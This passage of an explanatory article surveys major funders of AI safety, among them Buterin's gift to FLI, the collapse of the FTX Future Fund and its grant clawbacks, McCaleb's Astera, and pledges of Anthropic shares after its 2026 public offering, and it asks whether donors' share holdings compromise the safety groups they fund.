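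In March 2026 Buterin himself criticized FLI on X. He wrote that it had shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks, along with work on peace and on helping people find the truth, but had since turned to cultural and political campaigns. He said FLI justified the change by arguing that artificial general intelligence was coming quickly and that somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbyists.

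FLI wanted AI models and DNA synthesizers to refuse dangerous requests, an approach Buterin called "very fragile" because people can trick or retrain a model. He feared that when such controls failed, campaigners would demand a ban on open-source AI and then help one trusted company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, even though those agencies may be a source of the danger. But he praised FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human" declaration that had won support from both left and right.

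Buterin can do little except complain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no role in its decisions. Musk kept slightly more control over his 2015 grant to FLI by setting a payment schedule.

Buterin has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include air filters and early warning systems for pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what is true. He wants these to be open and widely shared, so that nobody needs to trust a single government or company to keep everyone safe.

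In a follow-up essay in January 2025 he accepted that this might not be enough. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if the danger became acute, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a fresh authorisation every week. The same authorisation would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's computers.

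Both Buterin and FLI would restrict AI in an emergency, so their dispute is mostly about who would hold that power, and partly about how much defences would help. In July 2025 Buterin criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argued that a world with such advanced medicine would also have much better protection against disease. That is plausible if the protection has reached most people before the attack, but air filters take years to install and a hostile AI could choose when to attack.

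Buterin's direct gifts to AI safety are much smaller than his gift to FLI. He gave MIRI about $764,000 in ether in 2017 and about $4.4 million in May 2021. More recently he set aside about $40 million for open defensive technology, including secure hardware, cybersecurity and pandemic detection, according to Particle.news's *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*. Little of that would usually count as AI safety, although he sees it as preparation for dangerous AI.

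### Sam Bankman-Fried

FLI still has an endowment from Buterin's coins, while many of Bankman-Fried's grantees had to return their grants or never received them. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and was the best-known example of "earning to give", the effective altruist idea of taking a high-paying job to donate the income.

In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Giving $1 billion would have made it one of the largest funders of work on existential risk. By September it had committed about $160 million in grants and investments. It moved fast partly by giving more than 100 outside people budgets from which to recommend grants, a method that Manifund later adopted.

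About a fifth of the money went to AI. The New York Times counted more than $530 million from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and individuals. FTX's investment in Anthropic made up $500 million of that, so the remaining $30 million or so is a better measure of their AI safety grants. It included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit developing an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September 2022.

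In September 2022 the fund also published its own estimates of the danger from AI and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. It put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 20%. Assuming such AI arrived by 2070, it estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. An essay that moved the 15% figure below 3% or above 75% could win the top prize.

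This was an unusually open way for a funder to test its beliefs, since a low enough estimate would have undermined the case for much of its spending. An obvious weakness was that the people who held the beliefs would also judge the arguments against them, though the fund planned to let a panel of skilled forecasters award some prizes too. FTX collapsed before the deadline, so the approach was never tested. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes.

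FTX failed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay. Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, had taken billions of dollars of customers' money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other offers. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it, but it had less to spend than a year earlier because Moskovitz's Facebook shares had fallen sharply.

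Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover money that it gave away in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. A company that sold chairs to a bankrupt firm can usually keep the payment because the firm got the chairs, but a charity has a weaker defence, even if it knew nothing about the fraud, because a donor gets nothing that creditors could sell. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

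The outcomes varied:

| Organisation | Money from FTX and related donors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Agreed to pay back the full amount |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Said in November 2022 that it would return the grant |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The estate went to court in 2023 to get its financial records |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Nearly $5 million, according to the estate | The estate demanded the money back |

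Effective Ventures was then the legal home of several leading effective altruist organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, so its repayment covers much more than AI safety. The Alignment Research Center had chosen to return its money without waiting for a demand, saying that it morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required.

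Even the $160 million overstates what the Future Fund contributed, because part of it never reached grantees, and some grantees later returned what they had received or spent heavily on lawyers. A careful nonprofit would keep large gifts from a new company in reserve for a couple of years, but that would defeat the purpose of a fund meant to start urgent work quickly.

Bankman-Fried named AI among the main threats to humanity's future, though in 2022 he campaigned more publicly on preventing pandemics. It is hard to know how sincere he was. When the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him online, days after the collapse, whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he said that a lot of it was. He later said that he had been referring to corporate image-making and had been sincere about giving. The size of his AI investment does not settle the question, since Anthropic was also an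 excellent financial investment.

In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He appealed, arguing that the trial had been unfair, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2025. In January 2026 President Trump told The New York Times that he did not intend to pardon him. Bankman-Fried asked the trial court for a new trial in February 2026.

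### Jed McCaleb

McCaleb turned his cryptocurrency into cash far more slowly than FLI did. He created Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange that he sold before it failed, and then co-founded the payments company Ripple. He held 9 billion coins of Ripple's currency, XRP. After he left, the company feared that his sales would crash the price, so the two sides agreed to limit them to a small fraction of daily trading. He took about eight years to sell all his coins, finishing in 2022, and raised around $3 billion.

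He was one of MIRI's more important early donors and has given it more than $600,000, over a third of what the Thiel Foundation gave. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists him and Tallinn among its major donors, without amounts. Topos develops mathematics for describing complicated systems. Some researchers hope to use this mathematics to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits.

Most of McCaleb's money for AI goes through the Astera Institute, a nonprofit he founded in 2020 to fund science and technology. Besides studying the safety of other people's systems, Astera has tried to develop artificial general intelligence itself through its Obelisk programme, which uses ideas from neuroscience about how brains learn and adapt. Supporters hope this approach will produce AI that is easier to understand than today's large language models. But if it succeeded, it would also create another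 route to powerful AI, so Obelisk's budget should not count as safety funding.

According to Manifund, the main AI safety project Astera backs is Simplex, a research group that studies how AI models represent the world internally. In a 2024 paper, its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, and their colleagues trained small language models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would keep updating the probability of each hidden state. The researchers calculated these probabilities exactly, and found the intricate geometric pattern they form inside the trained models too.

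This lets researchers predict what they should find inside a model before they look. However, the hidden processes in the experiment were simple enough to work out on paper, and nobody knows the true process behind human writing. Simplex still has to show that its method works on the models people use.

McCaleb has said much less in public about the chance of an AI catastrophe than Buterin or Tallinn have. His choices suggest that he takes the danger seriously but thinks researchers should work to understand intelligence better and build it differently, rather than stop building it.

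He also finances the Navigation Fund, a separate grantmaker whose causes include farm animal welfare, climate change and criminal justice. The fund once announced it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that this "seems to have not materialized" and that the figure has disappeared from the fund's website. The fund may still have made some smaller AI grants, but the $20 million a year was only an announced plan, so it doesn't count as money given.

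## Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares

The largest promises come from people who own shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and most of that money has not yet been given. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each brought in $81.3 billion, more than any earlier public offering, and implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, and at $87.64 two trading days later. The value of every gift promised in shares rises and falls with that price.

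Anthropic has also promised shares, separately from its founders and staff. In October 2026 it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company it owns, and committed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, but will not use the shares for lobbying or politics. Anthropic has given no date for the first payment.

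### The seven founders

Anthropic's seven founders, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, together hold about 1.69 billion shares. Each has pledged to give 80% of their stake to philanthropy, which comes to about 1.35 billion shares, or $112 billion at the offering price. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same shares at the price from Anthropic's latest private funding round.

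The founders' pledges are not binding. Anthropic described them in its filing for the share sale as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give to charities directly or put the shares into foundations and donor-advised funds first.

The founders are also subject to a lock-up, which stops insiders from selling large numbers of shares at once after a public offering. It prevents them from selling or transferring most of their shares for up to 365 days from November 18, 2026. The lock-up could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders may be able to sell or transfer some shares around mid-May 2027. Much of the $112 billion may therefore be unavailable to charities until autumn 2027.

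Company founders often hold on to shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders can give away most of theirs without losing it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders own. Founders keep their say in how those votes are cast as long as they hold 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering, so they could give away 98% and still outvote everyone else on those matters. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

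Some of the founders were interested in giving long before they were rich. Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to find the charities that do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his own donations.

Amodei has been open about the danger of what Anthropic builds. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, governments that use it to seize power, and mass unemployment. He argues that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, so it is better to have companies that care about safety among the leaders. In November 2026 he proposed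 laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz found the company's filing much milder. It mentions existential risk only briefly, and Anthropic makes clear that it will not slow down on its own.

In his essay, Amodei presents the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. He warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argues that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. A founder could keep the pledge without giving anything to AI safety, for example by donating the full amount to poor households.

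### The staff

Roughly half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. Canelakes reports, from plan documents filed with the offering, that Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for every share pledged by a newer employee.

If an early employee pledges 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 3,000, so charity gets 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at $83 a share. The employee's own shares account for $83,000 of that. If a newer employee pledges 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds only 1,000, and charity gets shares worth $166,000. Anthropic makes the match in Class N shares. These have no voting rights, but they generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity should be able to get the normal price.

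The other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share slightly reduces the percentage of the company they own. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving.

TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and Anthropic will add about $53 billion. At $83 a share, these sums would be about $20 billion and $46 billion. Their ratio implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the 3-to-1 match, so people who joined early will decide where most of the money goes. TechCrunch's better-known total of $156 billion also includes the Public Benefit Fund, which is about half of it, but leaves out the founders' pledges.

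Most employees face a 180-day lock-up, which could end a little sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Donor-advised funds may then delay the money for much longer. Suppose an employee moves 1,000 shares into one in June 2027. She can never take the shares back, but she has already secured her tax deduction and has no payout deadline, so she loses nothing by waiting. She might wait because she thinks the shares will rise, or because she is too busy to research charities. The gift would count as a 2027 donation even if no charity received any of it until 2040.

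Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides these accounts and works with Anthropic. He expects Anthropic's staff to give sooner than earlier donors did. "They are giving now, right?" he told Pollard. Nash has a commercial interest in promoting the accounts, but his prediction is plausible, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has little reason to save a donation for 2040. However, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

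### The early investors

Some donors who already funded AI safety research were also early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz and Schmidt took part, as did a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 to causes including preventing AI misuse and improving animal welfare.

Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies to displace investors who care less about safety and to keep a voice with the founders. By 2023 he had doubts, and told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation" because Anthropic was one more competitor in the AI race.

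Moskovitz was a board observer, which allowed him to attend meetings but not vote. According to Jacobine, he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he now wants Anthropic to slow down. Neither he nor Tallinn seems to have gained the influence he hoped for. Anthropic might have raced harder with other backers, but it would probably have found the money elsewhere.

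In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling it. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any shares or what it funds. Schmidt has not disclosed the size of his stake or any plan to give it away.

The biggest early backer was FTX, which paid $500 million in 2022 for about 8% of Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy sold roughly two-thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest that June for about $452 million. The sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the money went toward repaying customers and other creditors. Even if later share issues had shrunk the stake to 2% of the company, it would have been worth about $30 billion at the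 2026 offering price. But the managers had to repay people who had already waited more than a year, and keeping the shares of a single startup would have been reckless.

### Can safety groups judge Anthropic fairly?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company and burden its smaller rivals. Critics could easily make the same charge against nonprofits whose donors hold Anthropic shares, because these nonprofits' budgets grow when the shares rise, which gives them a motive to push for rules that help Anthropic.

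Other attacks from Trump's circle have less to do with money. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes a post by Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, about the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's approach to charity. Budowich cited Amodei's 2010 remark to GiveWell that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Health agencies make similar comparisons when they choose between programmes, though many people will dislike this one. The remark does not show that anyone's judgement depends on a share price.

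Some people in the safety movement have the opposite worry to Sacks's, that groups hoping for money from Anthropic's staff will be lenient with the company and avoid calling for a halt to AI development. Both complaints could be right, because a nonprofit that cared only about Anthropic's share price would support requiring startups to get expensive licences and oppose anything that slowed Anthropic down.

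Several recipients of this money criticise Anthropic or act against its interests. MIRI, which has had money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development that would destroy much of Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz, who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn and Moskovitz also help fund, accused Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its filing. Moskovitz himself criticised the company on the day it went public.

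The crude version of the charge is therefore wrong, but a milder version is harder to dismiss. MIRI and Mowshowitz have long-established reputations and funders who do not seem to mind their criticism. A new organisation that plans to ask a dozen Anthropic engineers for grants in 2027 may decide, without anyone else knowing, not to publish a harsh report about the company.

On October 22, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a rule for the shares it receives when it sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies instead of making grants. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, rather than stay with Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. According to Manifund, the rule is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's funding of AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect.

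Suppose Coefficient invests $20 million in a company that tests AI models, and a new law requiring such tests triples the company's value. The extra $40 million would belong to the malaria charity, so Coefficient would have no financial stake in the law. The charity says Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is uncertain.

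This is a sensible rule for new investments, but it doesn't address the larger problem, which is that the field's budget could still depend on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares had already gone to the unnamed nonprofit. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the budget depends on the value of those shares, even though the couple's own wealth no longer does. The rule also doesn't cover Anthropic's founders and staff, who may soon give through Coefficient. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to become the two main vehicles for the new money.

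Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is not entirely convincing, because Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former head, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. He no longer makes Coefficient's decisions, but many of the people who now make them have known Anthropic's leaders for years.

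The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, has a stricter policy of taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. It still planned to direct about $100 million in 2026, pooled from more than a dozen donors, so a fairly large funder can operate without Anthropic money. If every funder did the same, though, the field would turn away the largest new source of donations it has ever had. Selling the shares soon after each gift would remove most of the dependence on Anthropic's share price while giving up much less money. Grantees would still worry about what their next donor thinks, and the anonymity of donor-advised funds makes this influence harder to police.

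### How much may reach AI safety

Little of the new wealth has visibly gone to AI safety so far. The company's own gifts have mostly gone elsewhere:

- Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs.
- It pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI.
- It pledged $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme.
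- It gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Only the last of these is close to AI safety, and Canelakes classes it as policy spending, not charity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one of the founders will soon donate their own money to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, $37 billion a year would go to all causes combined. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would receive.

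Even a small fraction of this money would make a noticeable difference to the field. At $83 a share, the staff's pledges and the company's match come to about $66 billion. If 5% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $330 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient committed in 2025. The 5% is only an illustration, and these amounts would halve if the share price did.

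Other causes are competing for the same donors, and many have done more to prepare. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects new donors to support such work later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built a supply chain for the cheap mobile phones that recipients need to receive payments. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. He added that effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on one funder.

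Advisers are also getting ready. On October 30 Coefficient put Joe Huston in charge of expanding its service for major donors, and it is looking for people who will give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy designs giving plans for donors who give at least $1 million a year. It had 37 staff at the start of November, ten of them working on AI, and had earlier said it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026.

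These are small teams for the sums involved. Julian Hazell of Coefficient has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If tens of billions of dollars in shares become free to sell in May 2027, much of the money could sit in donor-advised funds because nobody has had time to find good uses for it. Donors could instead give it to the few large organisations they have already heard of, which would be quicker but would not help new groups.

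People in the field also disagree about what these donors will fund. Critics expect Anthropic's staff to fund technical research and neglect political advocacy. Many of the staff are engineers who believe that research can make AI safe, and a campaign to halt AI development would target their own employer. The critics want individual donors to make up for this by funding lobbying groups instead of research.

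Anthropic's gift to Public First Action shows that Anthropic money can pay for advocacy. But the gift funded a campaign for safeguards, which the company supports, so it is little evidence of whether anyone there would fund a campaign to stop Anthropic. Employees also disagree with one another and with the company, and some may well fund groups that Anthropic would not.

The tax and matching rules will push even those employees toward research. US charities may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates, so money in a donor-advised fund is ill-suited to politics. An early employee who pledges 1,000 shares worth $83 each can direct $332,000 to a research charity with the match. To fund a political campaign for a halt, the same employee would have to sell the shares, pay tax on the gain and forgo the match, and would have less than $83,000 to give.
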